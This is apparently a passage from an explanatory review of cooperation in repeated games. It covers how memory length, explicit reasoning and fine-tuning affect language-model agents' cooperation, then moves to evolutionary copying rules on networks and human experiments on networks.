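| Llama-4-Scout | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% |

All five models cooperated more with a long, mostly invented history than with a short, real one, so length alone cannot explain the fall in cooperation. The effect faded as the share of real rounds grew, and with 40 real rounds Llama-4-Scout cooperated only 11.6% of the time.

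However, the replacement both removed the defections and added dozens of examples of cooperation, and the models may simply have continued that pattern. Replacing the old rounds with neutral text of the same length would show how much removing the defections achieves by itself.

A second version, in the traveller's dilemma, mixed invented rounds of mutual defection with invented rounds of cooperation. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after a purely cooperative invented history and 3.1% after a mixed one. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time in both versions, but its mixed history may have contained hardly any defections. The mixture followed the original proportions of high and low claims, and if those proportions came from Llama's own games, they would reflect that it almost always claimed 5.

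### Removing explicit reasoning

Next, Liu and colleagues told the agents to give only their choice. With 80 rounds of history, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game from 6.9% to 100%, the largest change for any model. For each model, they highlight the game with the largest change, which exaggerates the typical effect. Averaged over all 28 combinations, cooperation fell from 77% with two rounds of history to 50% with 80 when the agents reasoned explicitly, and from 75% to 60% when they gave only their choice. Explicit reasoning therefore made the fall nearly twice as large but did not cause all of it.

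Cooperation fell steeply in some models even when they were told to output only an action. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 90.6% to 1.6% in the trust game, but it may have reasoned anyway, because OpenAI built the GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer. That explanation doesn't apply to Llama-4-Scout, which fell from 42.7% to 10.2% in the same game.

Reasoning sometimes increased cooperation. In the public goods game with a history length of two or 80 rounds, Gemma never cooperated without reasoning, but cooperated 74% and 53% of the time with it. The results without reasoning at three rounds are suspect. Gemma cooperated 79.2% of the time at that length but never at any other, and several other models show similar jumps towards their results with reasoning. Liu and colleagues may have mixed up the two conditions at three rounds.

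Reasoning also accounts for part of the low cooperation among agents with no history. Without reasoning, these agents cooperated 52% of the time on average, compared with 23% with it. A model that cooperates by default can do so without a record of past rounds, but one that first compares the payoffs may need evidence that its partner will reciprocate.

### Pairing short and long memories

If both agents have long memories, each may defect only because the other does. Liu and colleagues therefore paired an agent that saw two rounds of a trust game with one that saw 80, with no other difference between them. In all five models tested, the agent with the shorter memory cooperated more, by 10 to 28 percentage points. A longer memory thus made an agent less cooperative even when its partner was more willing to cooperate.

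The agent with the longer memory also earned more than its partner. In the Llama-4-Scout pair, the agent with the short memory cooperated 32.3% of the time and the agent with the long memory 4.2%. When only one agent cooperates, the defector earns 18 points more, so this gap of 28.1 percentage points gave the agent with the long memory a lead of about 5 points a round. The cooperation rates imply that it earned about 9 points a round and its partner between 3.7 and 4.0. Agents earned 8.4 points each when both had short memories and 4.3 each when both had long memories.

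For this model, the choice of memory length is a prisoner's dilemma. Each user gains by giving their own agent the longer memory, whichever memory the other agent has, but both users do better if both choose the shorter than if both choose the longer. The rates for the other models are too imprecise to establish the same ordering. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite dilemma in a theoretical model, where players with simpler strategies often win out although the group does best if everyone uses the more complex ones.

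Liu and colleagues describe distrust spreading from agents with long memories to the rest of the group in the three-player public goods game. GPT-OSS-20B's results fit this description. Its groups cooperated 47.4% of the time when all three agents had short memories and 28.2% when one had a long memory. But Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rose from 82.6% to 88.7% with one long-memory agent and 90.1% with two, then dropped to 45.8% with three.

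### Training a model to look ahead

The agents' explanations suggest why they stopped cooperating. In the trust game, a Gemma agent with two rounds of history decided to break the pattern by cooperating after a defection. Another Gemma agent, with 80 rounds, noted that its partner always defected and decided to keep defecting too. Liu and colleagues counted words across all the explanations and found that agents with longer histories talked less about cooperation but no more about betrayal. In GPT-OSS-20B's explanations, cooperative words were 57% rarer with 80 rounds of history than with two, and defensive words were also slightly rarer.

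They also compared words about the future with words about risk and past patterns. At 80 rounds, forward-looking words made up 50% of the total in the combinations they class as immune and 34% in the others. This difference may be as much a result of cooperation as a cause, because the forward-looking list includes phrases such as "mutual benefit", which an agent might use just to describe a successful game.

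To test whether forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation, they trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 forward-looking explanations from the public goods game. Another language model had selected these by their style of reasoning, regardless of the choice that followed. At 80 rounds, the training raised Mistral's cooperation from 50.3% to 99.9% in the public goods game, from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveller's dilemma.

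But 98% of the explanations selected for their forward-looking style ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead. Training also raised cooperation when histories were short, from 37.8% to 92.1% with two rounds of history in the trust game, so it did not specifically repair the effect of a long memory.

Liu and colleagues argue that the improvement in games the model wasn't trained on shows a change in reasoning, since the cooperative action can have a different label there. But their game descriptions label the cooperative action A0 in three of the four games, including the one used for training. The traveller's dilemma, where cooperation is A3, is a better test. The trained model cooperated more there too, but at some history lengths, between an eighth and a quarter of its runs still collapsed into low claims. Training a second copy on cooperative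 choices with no forward-looking explanation would help separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of copying the choices.

### How far the results generalize

Each combination of model, game and history length had only three runs, and their results sometimes differed widely. With 40 rounds of history, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2% cooperation in the traveller's dilemma, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. Those figures fit one run of nearly constant cooperation and two of nearly constant defection. A longer history may therefore make the outcome depend more on the first few rounds, rather than steadily lowering cooperation in every game.

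All the agents in a game ran on the same model, and the prompt told them to maximize their total payoff in the long run. This instruction may have helped agents with short memories forgive a recent defection. All seven models were open, and the best models available in late 2026 are considerably more capable than any of them.

*How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) reports a similar decline in a closed model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the simulation, 100 agents move around a plane and play a prisoner's dilemma with everyone nearby. Each agent sees up to three past interactions with each neighbour. When agents had assigned personalities, cooperation fell from 90% with no history to 26% with one interaction and 8% with three. Without personalities, the corresponding rates were 96%, 83% and 51%.

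These agents cooperated most when given no history, which appears to contradict Liu and colleagues. Even then, the prompt showed what each neighbour was currently doing, so the agents had roughly the information that one round of history gives. This may be why cooperation started high and only fell as history was added.

The decline may have been so rapid because the simulation randomly reversed 3% of each agent's choices. Even a cooperative neighbour therefore defected occasionally, and a longer record was more likely to include one of these accidental defections. Hishiki and colleagues also found that agents wrote more negatively about the past when they remembered more of it. They saw this within the first 30 steps and interpret it as a property of the model, but defection may already have spread by then.

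An older experiment suggests, by contrast, that a long record can also lead a model to cooperate when it should not. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) had models play 100 rounds against an opponent that always defected. Meta's Llama 2 learned to defect within about ten rounds. It kept defecting when shown only the last ten rounds, but when shown the whole game, it gradually returned to full cooperation after round 50. The length of the record did not change how Llama 3 or GPT-3.5 behaved.

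### Selective forgetting

If remembering old defections makes agents cooperate less, deleting only those memories might help. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using two OpenAI and two Google models over 20 rounds. After 14 rounds, they deleted the records of the opponent's defections, cut the history to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged.

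None of the deletions restored cooperation. Cooperation fell by 5.1 percentage points with the defections deleted and by 5.4 points with nothing deleted. But the opponent always defected, so an agent that resumed cooperating would have been exploited again. The experiment therefore cannot show whether forgetting helps two agents that are both inclined to cooperate.

In half of the runs, agents wrote reflections on the game that stayed in later prompts. Monoli and colleagues deleted the defection records but kept these reflections. Cooperation then fell by 9.3 points among agents with reflections and by only 0.8 points among the others. An agent that has written that its opponent cannot be trusted may keep acting on that conclusion after the defection records are gone.

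A designer can avoid this by controlling everything that enters the prompt. In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that makes each decision from a new prompt containing only selected records instead of a running transcript. They did not study cooperation, but the same design would let an experimenter remove defections, reflections or both from the prompt and compare the results.

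### What a short memory leaves out

A short memory seems to help language models mainly by hiding past defections. In all five models, agents with two real rounds in memory cooperated less than agents with 80 mostly invented ones, the opposite of what would be expected if shortness itself were the benefit. A two-round window works as a crude rule of forgiveness because any defection disappears from view after two rounds, whether it was a rare mistake or a deliberate attempt at exploitation.

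A long record contains the information needed to tell accidental defections from deliberate ones. Suppose a partner means to cooperate every time but defects by accident in 3% of rounds, as in the simulation by Hishiki and colleagues. The chance that it never defects is 94% over two rounds but only 9% over 80. Yet 80 rounds with two or three scattered defections are better evidence of a reliable partner than two rounds with none. An agent that weighed the evidence this way would not need to forget, but most of the models Liu and colleagues tested did not weigh it this way once defections had built up.

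## When does copying successful neighbours spread cooperation?

An agent that copies by payoff only has to see who is earning more, and doesn't need to remember what its partners did. In most models of copying, each agent either cooperates with everyone or defects against everyone. Proportional imitation then ends in full defection in a well-mixed population, where both types meet the same mix of partners.

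Agents on a network copy their neighbours, so cooperators tend to end up beside other cooperators, and defectors beside other defectors. Cooperators therefore tend to receive more help than defectors do. If this extra help is worth more to them than what they give up by helping, they earn more than defectors and their neighbours copy them.

### A cluster on a ring

The smallest example is a ring, where each agent has two neighbours (k = 2) and plays the donation game with both. Where a cluster of cooperators borders a cluster of defectors, the agents nearest the boundary earn the following:

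| | Inner cooperator | Edge cooperator | Edge defector | Inner defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 2b − 2c | b − 2c | b | 0 |
| With b = 3, c = 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The defector at the boundary always earns 2c more than the cooperator beside it. Cooperation can therefore spread only if agents also take into account those one step further from the boundary when deciding whom to copy.

Suppose agents are replaced under a "vacancy rule", in which a randomly chosen agent leaves the ring and a newcomer takes its place and copies one of the two neighbours, favouring the one that earned more. If the edge defector leaves, the newcomer chooses between an edge cooperator that earned b − 2c and an inner defector that earned 0. If the edge cooperator leaves, it chooses between an inner cooperator that earned 2b − 2c and an edge defector that earned b. In both cases the cooperator earned more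 exactly when b is greater than 2c, so the cluster of cooperators tends to grow above that threshold.

Now suppose that nobody leaves. Instead, a randomly chosen agent reviews its strategy and either keeps it or copies one of its two neighbours, with its own payoff counting in the same way as theirs. The threshold under this rule is easiest to find for weak selection, where payoffs only slightly affect who gets copied. The agent then picks each of the three strategies with a probability close to one third, and slightly more if that strategy earned more than the average of the three. For the edge defector, the three payoffs average (2b − 2c)/3, and the neighbouring cooperator's payoff of b − 2c is above this average when b > 4c. For the edge cooperator, they average (4b − 4c)/3, and the neighbouring defector's payoff of b is below this average when b > 4c. The cluster therefore tends to grow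 only if b > 4c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation spreads under the vacancy rule, but defection spreads under the review rule. Under the vacancy rule, the cooperator outscores the defector in both comparisons, 1 to 0 and 4 to 3. Under the review rule, the edge defector also counts its own 3 points, which it got by exploiting the cooperator next to it.

The Fermi rule, which Willis and colleagues gave their simulated users, is worse still for cooperators on a ring. An agent using it compares itself with one neighbour at a time, so the only comparison across the boundary is between the edge cooperator and the edge defector. The defector earns 2c more however large the benefit b is, so raising b does not help the cooperators.

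### From the ring to other networks

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) extended the thresholds to networks in which every agent has k neighbours. The Fermi entry in the table below comes from *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006), which showed that pairwise comparison is equivalent to a rule that never favours cooperation, under which successful agents impose their strategy on a random neighbour.

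| Copying rule | Ring | k neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancy rule | b/c > 2 | b/c > k |
| Review rule | b/c > 4 | b/c > k + 2 |
| Fermi rule | never | never |

The condition b/c > k follows from comparing a cooperator and a defector that compete for a vacant place. The cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours, which is worth b, but it loses c for each of its k neighbours. It therefore does better if b is greater than kc. When an agent compares itself directly with a neighbour, this advantage disappears, because the cooperator in the pair is itself one of the defector's neighbours. Both then have the same number of cooperating neighbours on average, but the cooperator still loses kc.

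The agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* played a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. With these values, the vacancy rule would favour cooperation if each agent had at most four neighbours, and the review rule would favour it if each had at most two. Adding connections makes cooperation harder because each cooperator's neighbourhood becomes more like the whole population.

These rules assume that selection is weak, the network never changes, the population is much larger than k, and each agent treats all its neighbours alike, with no memory or reputation. The derivation for general networks also uses an approximation designed for networks without loops. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the derivation in simulations with 100 and 500 agents that had between two and ten neighbours on average, starting each run with one cooperator among defectors. The vacancy rule's threshold was necessary but not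 quite sufficient, and it was more accurate in the larger populations. According to *Games on graphs*, a later review, exact methods have since confirmed the result.

*Evolutionary games on cycles* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) gives the thresholds for a ring of N agents without the approximation, as 2 + 4/(N − 4) for the vacancy rule and 4 + 18/(N − 6) for the review rule. With ten agents, b/c must exceed about 2.7 under the vacancy rule and 8.5 under the review rule, instead of 2 and 4. Cooperation spreads less easily on small rings because a cluster has to start with a single cooperator, which loses 2c and receives nothing, and this poor start matters more when fewer steps follow.

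A lone agent whose strategy did not affect its payoff would take over a population of N with probability 1/N. Selection "favours" cooperation if a lone cooperator is more likely than that to take over and a lone defector is less likely. On a ring of 100 agents with b = 5 and c = 1, if payoffs make up a thousandth of what determines success, a lone cooperator takes over about 1.1% of the time instead of 1%. Even above the rule's threshold, most lone cooperators die out.

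Many real networks have ties of unequal strength. Ohtsuki and colleagues suggest that someone with many acquaintances but few close ties may have a low effective k, which would make cooperation easier. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) develops this idea into a measure called effective degree for networks in which every agent's ties add up to the same total strength.

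### Cooperation that survives experiments

The economic model in Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked (1998), *Altruists, Egoists, and Hooligans in a Local Interaction Model*, also uses a ring but does not need weak selection. Each agent compares the average payoffs of the cooperators and the defectors among itself and its two neighbours, then adopts the strategy with the higher average. An edge defector compares its cooperating neighbour's payoff, b − 2c, with b/2, the average of its own payoff and the inner defector's. It switches if b is greater than 4c, the same threshold as under the review rule.

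Above that threshold, Eshel and colleagues found that the population settles into either universal defection or a state where at least 60% cooperate. A block of three cooperators can survive because the one in the middle earns enough to keep the two at the ends from switching. Defectors in a long block mostly have one another as neighbours and earn nothing, so the block shrinks until two remain, or until it alternates between one and three. The lowest share of cooperators that can last is therefore three for every two defectors, or 60%. If the agents start with random strategies, a large ring almost certainly contains a block of cooperators big enough to grow.

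Occasional experiments help cooperation spread in this model. A lone defector among cooperators earns 2b and its neighbours copy it, but defection spreads only to those neighbours before the defectors' payoffs fall. When two small blocks of defectors merge, the merged block shrinks again. To eliminate cooperation, experiments would have to break up every block of cooperators at about the same time, and the number of experiments this takes grows with the size of the ring. Moving from universal defection to widespread cooperation takes only three adjacent agents trying cooperation in the same period. If each agent experiments in 1% of periods, a given trio does so once in a million periods, but a ring of 1,000 agents contains 1,000 such trios, so it happens somewhere about once in 1,000 periods.

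The result requires agents that copy, because agents that worked out their best reply would always defect. Copying also fails to spread cooperation if each cooperator's help reaches everyone on the ring, because every defector then earns more than every cooperator. If b is less than 4c, the agents' experiments leave only defection.

### Lattices and the timing of updates

Martin Nowak and Robert May popularised the spatial prisoner's dilemma in 1992 with a model on a square grid. *Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006) describes a version in which each agent plays its eight neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets T from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero or nearly zero. An exploited cooperator therefore loses almost nothing compared with mutual defection, which makes this a mild form of the dilemma. After each round, all agents simultaneously adopt the strategy of the highest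 earner among themselves and their neighbours.

Whether cooperators or defectors advance depends partly on the shape of the boundary between them. Along a straight boundary, a defector has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T, while the cooperator facing it has five and earns 5, so cooperators advance if T is below 5/3. A defector at the corner of a square block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T, which exceeds the 8 points of a fully surrounded cooperator if T is above 8/5. Cooperators dominate when T is below 8/5, and defectors dominate when it is above 5/3. Between these values, cooperators advance along straight boundaries but lose ground at corners, so the pattern keeps changing, though the share of cooperators stays near 30% from most starting points.

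A single cooperator dies out immediately, as on the ring. In a square of four cooperators, each earns 3 points, while the defectors around the square earn at most 2T, so the square grows if T is below 3/2.

Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that people and animals rarely all change their behaviour at the same moment. They reran Nowak and May's simulation on a grid of 99 by 99 agents, starting with one defector in the centre. With simultaneous updating, they reproduced the shifting patterns of cooperators and defectors. When at most one agent updated at a time, every agent was defecting within about a hundred generations.

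Nowak's chapter accepts that timing matters but argues that cooperators can survive without simultaneous updating. In one example, nine cooperators expand into a world of defectors although agents update one by one. That example sets the temptation, T, at 1.59, just below the 8/5 at which defectors start to win at corners. Huberman and Glance tested shifting patterns, which arise at temptations where both sides can advance. The two findings are therefore compatible. Random timing makes straight boundaries ragged, which according to Nowak favours defectors, so it could destroy cooperation in that range without destroying it at lower temptations.

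Huberman and Glance also let agents update one at a time using old payoffs. More cooperation survived when the delay was longer. Here, a limit on what agents knew helped them cooperate, though the simulation does not establish how far this effect extends beyond this grid.

### Agents with many neighbours

Real networks often have hubs, a few agents with far more connections than the rest. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco found that such networks make cooperation much more likely to survive when payoffs strongly affect who gets copied, as *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* recounts.

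Hubs help cooperation spread because they play more games. Suppose a hub has 20 neighbours, ten of whom cooperate, in a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. If the hub cooperates, it earns 10 × 3 − 20 × 1 = 10 points. A defecting neighbour with only two neighbours of its own earns at most 6, so it copies the hub. As more neighbours cooperate, the hub's payoff rises towards 40. A defecting hub starts with 30 points and its neighbours copy it too, but each cooperator that does so lowers the hub's payoff by 3. Once that payoff has fallen far enough, the hub may copy a cooperator.

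This depends on agents comparing total payoffs. The cooperating hub in the example at first earns 0.5 points per game and the small defector earns 3, so agents that compared averages would copy the defector. It also depends on strong selection. In Ohtsuki and colleagues' weak-selection simulations, uneven networks gave cooperators no such advantage, and those with many connections per agent required a somewhat higher b/c than the simple rule predicts.

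### A game in which neighbourhoods reduce cooperation

Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli showed in 2004 that spatial structure can also reduce cooperation. They studied the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a bank of snow. If either shovels, both get home, which is worth b to each. Shovelling costs c, which they split if both shovel. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a driver whose partner refuses to shovel does better by shovelling alone, provided b is greater than c.

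Let b be 5 and c be 4. In a well-mixed population of defectors, a lone cooperator gets 1 from each meeting while the others get almost nothing, so they copy it. Cooperators spread until they make up a third of the population, when both strategies earn the same. On a ring, the lone cooperator gets a total of 2 from its two neighbours, but each neighbour gets 5 from the cooperator's work. Under "follow the best", the cooperator therefore copies a neighbour and cooperation disappears.

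Local copying thus compares a cooperator with the defectors who profit from it, rather than with the many who get nothing. Clustering compensates cooperators less in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma, because a cooperator's help is worth most to a partner who would otherwise be stuck. *Cooperation in structured populations*, on Hauert's EvoLudo website, reports that for agents that always cooperate or always defect, spatial structure promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and reduces it in the snowdrift game.

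When agents cooperate with some probability instead of always or never, the timing of their updates can determine whether spatial structure raises or lowers cooperation. In one example on EvoLudo, agents on a grid cooperate about 10% of the time if they all update together, compared with 30% in a well-mixed population. If they update at different times, spatial structure raises cooperation instead.

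### Copying a direct rival

The best-known economic example of copying that undermines cooperation is a 1997 model by Fernando Vega-Redondo. Several firms sell the same product, and each produces as much as the most profitable firm did, apart from rare experiments with other amounts. The firms could keep the price high if they all restricted their output, but they end up at the competitive outcome, where the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

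An example with three firms illustrates the mechanism. The profit on each unit is 12 minus the total number of units sold. The firms earn most together if each sells 2 units, for a profit of 12 each. The table shows what happens when one firm tries a different output.

| Output of each firm at first | Profit of each at first | One firm changes to | Its new profit | New profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
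| 2 | 12 | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | −5 | −4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The firm that raises its output from 3 to 4 lowers its own profit from 9 to 8. But its rivals' profits fall to 6, so it becomes the most profitable firm and they copy it. All three then produce 4 and make no profit. If one firm then raises or lowers its output, it does worse than its rivals, so nobody copies it.

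Firms that each calculated their best reply would have stopped at 3 units and kept a profit of 9. Copying therefore leaves them worse off than selfish calculation would, the reverse of what Eshel and colleagues found on their ring. The results differ because these firms all sell in one market, so a firm that hurts a rival more than itself looks successful to anyone comparing the two. Customers do gain from the lower price.

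Ohtsuki and Nowak make a related point about the ring, that cooperation can spread when agents compete over a wider range than they interact. Under the vacancy rule, the two agents competing to fill a place are not neighbours on a large ring, so neither has earned its payoff at the other's expense, whereas under the Fermi rule an agent compares itself with someone it has just played. But interaction has to stay local. When Ohtsuki and Nowak let agents copy only their neighbours on the ring but play with the entire population, none of the three rules they studied allowed cooperation in the donation game, because cooperators no longer received more help than defectors.

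Copying firms other than one's direct rivals does not always spread restraint. Suppose there are many towns with three firms each. Each firm earns 12 if all three in its town sell 2 units, and nothing if all three sell 4, so copying between towns could spread restraint. But the most profitable firm in any town is one that sells 3 units while its two rivals sell 2. It earns 15, so firms that copied the best individual would copy it. Firms that compared towns by average profit would instead prefer the town where everyone sells 2, because its average is 12, compared with about 11.7 in the town where one firm sells 3.

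*When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies this distinction in public goods games whose players belong to one or more groups. Under individual-based copying, a player picks one of its groups at random and then favours the members with the highest payoffs. Under group-based copying, it favours the group with the highest average payoff and then copies a random member. In the four-player game with doubled contributions, a group with three contributors averages 1.75 units per player, and a group with one contributor averages 1.25. A player who copies a random member of the better group copies a contributor three times out of four, while one who copies the highest earner in either group copies a free-rider.

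Wang and colleagues compared networks by dividing the multiplier required for cooperation by the average group size. At a value of 1, contributors get back all they put in, so there is no longer a dilemma. Across five networks of political collaboration, the average value was 0.10 for group-based copying, 0.85 when players favoured both successful groups and successful members, and 1.21 for individual-based copying. The value was below 1 in 99.69% of 12,082 small artificial networks with group-based copying, but in only 0.02% with individual-based copying.

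These calculations assume that selection is weak and that players can observe a group's average payoff. Cooperation counts as favoured if it is more common than defection in the long run. When players could also copy one another's copying rule, cooperators were the most likely to use the group-based rule, so the rule and cooperation supported each other.

### Copying the majority as well

People also copy what is common, not just what pays. Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, combined the two motives in simulations of 1,000 agents with four neighbours on average. Every agent takes part in a public goods game centred on itself and in one centred on each neighbour. It then looks at one random neighbour and copies its strategy with probability

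α × (payoff advantage) + (1 − α) × (local share)

The payoff advantage is the neighbour's lead as a fraction of the largest possible lead, or zero if the neighbour earned less. The local share is the proportion of agents in the neighbourhood, including the agent itself, that behave like this neighbour. With α = 1, only payoffs count. Lower values add conformity, so an agent may copy a neighbour that earned less. Each agent has its own fixed α.

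The effect of conformity depends on the network. Manfredi and colleagues first placed the agents on a ring, each linked to the two nearest agents on either side. When only payoffs influenced copying and the multiplier was 4, most agents cooperated, although contributors got back only 0.8 of each unit they contributed. Cooperation survived even though agents compared themselves with one neighbour at a time, as under the Fermi rule. But payoffs had a strong influence here, and a defector at the boundary of a cluster of cooperators could also compare itself with a cooperator from deeper inside.

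Without conformity, a few defectors always remained on this ring, because an isolated defector earns more than any of its neighbours and has no reason to copy them. With even slight conformity, the population reached full cooperation, because an isolated defector is in a local minority and eventually adopts its neighbours' strategy even though it earns more. With a multiplier of 2 or less, defectors took over with or without conformity.

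When Manfredi and colleagues randomly rewired 5% of the links in a regular ring, cooperation needed a higher multiplier. At a multiplier of 3, payoff-based copying led almost entirely to defection, whereas the regular ring had alternated between full defection and high cooperation. The rewired links created shortcuts that let defectors into otherwise compact clusters. Conformity hardly changed the average level of cooperation on the rewired networks.

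On networks with hubs, conformity reduced cooperation. A cooperating hub that responds only to payoffs rarely copies a neighbour with few connections, because the hub earns so much more. If the hub also conforms, a defecting majority around it can make it defect, and its neighbours then copy it. When payoffs and conformity had about equal weight on average, cooperation was far lower than with payoffs alone at a multiplier of 3. The two matched only at a multiplier of 5, where each contributor in a group of five gets its full contribution back.

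When conformity dominated, the networks with hubs ended in full cooperation about half the time for any multiplier of 3 or more. Half the agents had cooperated at the start and payoffs had little influence, so these populations may have followed whichever strategy gained an early lead. Manfredi and colleagues did not vary the starting share of cooperators, which would have tested this. They review earlier work on pairwise games in which conformity stopped harming cooperation on networks with hubs if agents with more connections conformed less.

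## Do people and language models in networks copy their successful neighbours?

In models of copying, agents notice which neighbour earns more and switch to that neighbour's behaviour. Experimenters test whether people do this by placing them on a network, showing them what each neighbour chose and earned, and letting them choose again.

### People on a grid

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, built an experiment as close as possible to Nowak and May's simulation. They placed 169 students on a 13-by-13 grid whose opposite edges joined, so everyone had eight neighbours. In each round, a student made one choice, to cooperate or defect, for the games with all eight neighbours. Each game paid 7 cents to each player if both cooperated, 10 cents to a player who defected against a cooperator, and nothing to a player whose partner defected. This is a weak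 prisoner's dilemma because, as *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* explains, a player facing a defector loses nothing by cooperating.

If the students had followed the best, cooperation should have had a good chance. Defecting against a cooperator paid about 1.43 times the 7 cents for mutual cooperation, and cooperators dominate in Nowak's version of the grid when that ratio is below 1.6. When Grujić and colleagues simulated "follow the best" on their own grid, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100%, depending on the starting pattern. Among the students, more than half cooperated at first, but the share fell for about 25 rounds and then settled near 20%. In another part of the experiment, the students changed places after every round and cooperation stayed around 20% throughout, so having fixed neighbours made little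 lasting difference.

Grujić and colleagues found no evidence that the students copied their best-paid neighbour, though some may have done so. More than 70% of the students' choices were consistent with copying, but with only two options, many would match by chance. To find out how many, the researchers rearranged the students on the grid 1,000 times, keeping each person's sequence of choices but changing the neighbours. The rearranged grids produced about as many matches as the real one. In a questionnaire afterwards, no student claimed to have copied the best-paid neighbour.

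The number of cooperating neighbours was a better guide to what students did, at least after they had cooperated themselves. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected were no more likely to switch to cooperation when more of their neighbours had cooperated, and perhaps slightly less. Grujić and colleagues call this pattern "moody" conditional cooperation. In the last part of the experiment, 91 of the 169 students fitted it, 69 always or mostly defected, and nine always or mostly cooperated. In simulations of this mix, all three types earned about the same, so copying based on payoffs would not have given any of them much of an advantage.

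Traulsen and colleagues (2010) had run a similar experiment on 4-by-4 grids, which leave little room for clusters of cooperators. Grujić and colleagues report that fixed neighbours hardly raised cooperation there either, and that people cooperated more often in more cooperative surroundings. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the decisions of 400 players, in 15 groups with fixed neighbours and ten with changing ones. According to the paper's full title, the way these players updated their choices did not promote cooperation.

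### The shape of the network and the value of cooperating

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012) tested whether hubs help people cooperate, as they do in some simulations. According to *Gender Differences in Cooperation*, the players were 1,229 final-year students from 42 Spanish high schools. They played the same weak prisoner's dilemma, 625 on a grid with four neighbours each and 604 on an uneven network with between two and 16 each. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reports average cooperation of 36.8% on the grid and 40.5% on the uneven network. When neighbours changed every round, the averages were 29.2% and 32.2%.

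The way earnings were displayed may partly explain why hubs made so little difference. In theory, hubs help because they play more games and therefore earn more in total. But in the instructions that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues reproduce, the display scales each neighbour's earnings to the player's own number of neighbours. For example, if a neighbour with two neighbours earned 10 points, a player with five would see 25. A hub's extra games therefore gave it no visible advantage. The experiment shows that an uneven network does little for cooperation when people see scaled earnings, but they might have reacted differently to totals.

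Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) found that a fixed network can sustain cooperation among people. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) describes their experiment, in which people played on a ring with two, four or six neighbours each. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received two, four or six times that amount. Of the nine combinations, cooperation became established in the three where the ratio of benefit to cost exceeded the number of neighbours. In those three, cooperators also had a larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors did.

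Theory gives this threshold, b/c > k, for the vacancy rule, but people can produce it without copying anyone. A player who cooperates loses c for each of k neighbours. If this leads one would-be defector among them to cooperate, the player gains b, which exceeds the total loss of kc when b/c > k. Players who respond only to what their neighbours do could therefore sustain cooperation, or fail to, at the same values of b/c and k as players who copy successful neighbours.

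Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, chose payoffs that met this condition, with four neighbours and b/c = 5. They expected 45% to 60% cooperation, based on Rand and colleagues' results, but observed only 30% to 40%.

The other experiments did not use donation games, but they have a comparable ratio. In the game with payoffs of 7 and 10, a partner's cooperation is worth 7 to a cooperator and 10 to a defector, or 8.5 on average. Cooperating costs 3 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector, or 1.5 on average. The ratio is therefore about 5.7.

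| Experiment | Neighbours (k) | b/c | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grujić and colleagues | 8 | 5.7 | Settled near 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 4 | 5.7 | 36.8% on average |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 4 | 5 | 30–40% |
| Rand and colleagues | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | Established where b/c > k |

The condition explains the low cooperation on the grid with eight neighbours, but not in the two experiments with four. How far b/c exceeds k may matter. In those two experiments, b/c was only 1.25 to 1.4 times k. Rand and colleagues ran their longer games with b/c = 6 and k = 2, a ratio three times k, and measured the nine combinations over only about 15 rounds. Cooperation in the combinations closest to the threshold might have declined if people had played on. But the number of rounds cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the decline in Grujić and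 Lenaerts' experiment came in the first ten.

### What people do when they see their neighbours' earnings

Grujić and Lenaerts mainly aimed to test directly for copying. They had 144 people play 50 rounds in groups of 16. Players in five groups saw what their neighbours chose and earned, while players in the other four saw only the choices. Players who cannot see earnings cannot easily copy their more successful neighbours, so a difference between the two conditions would be evidence of copying.

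When earnings were visible, people tended to switch to the behaviour of neighbours who earned more, especially when the gap was larger. Grujić and Lenaerts relate this to an earlier market experiment by Apesteguia and colleagues, where people's copying of successful competitors also depended on the size of the gap.

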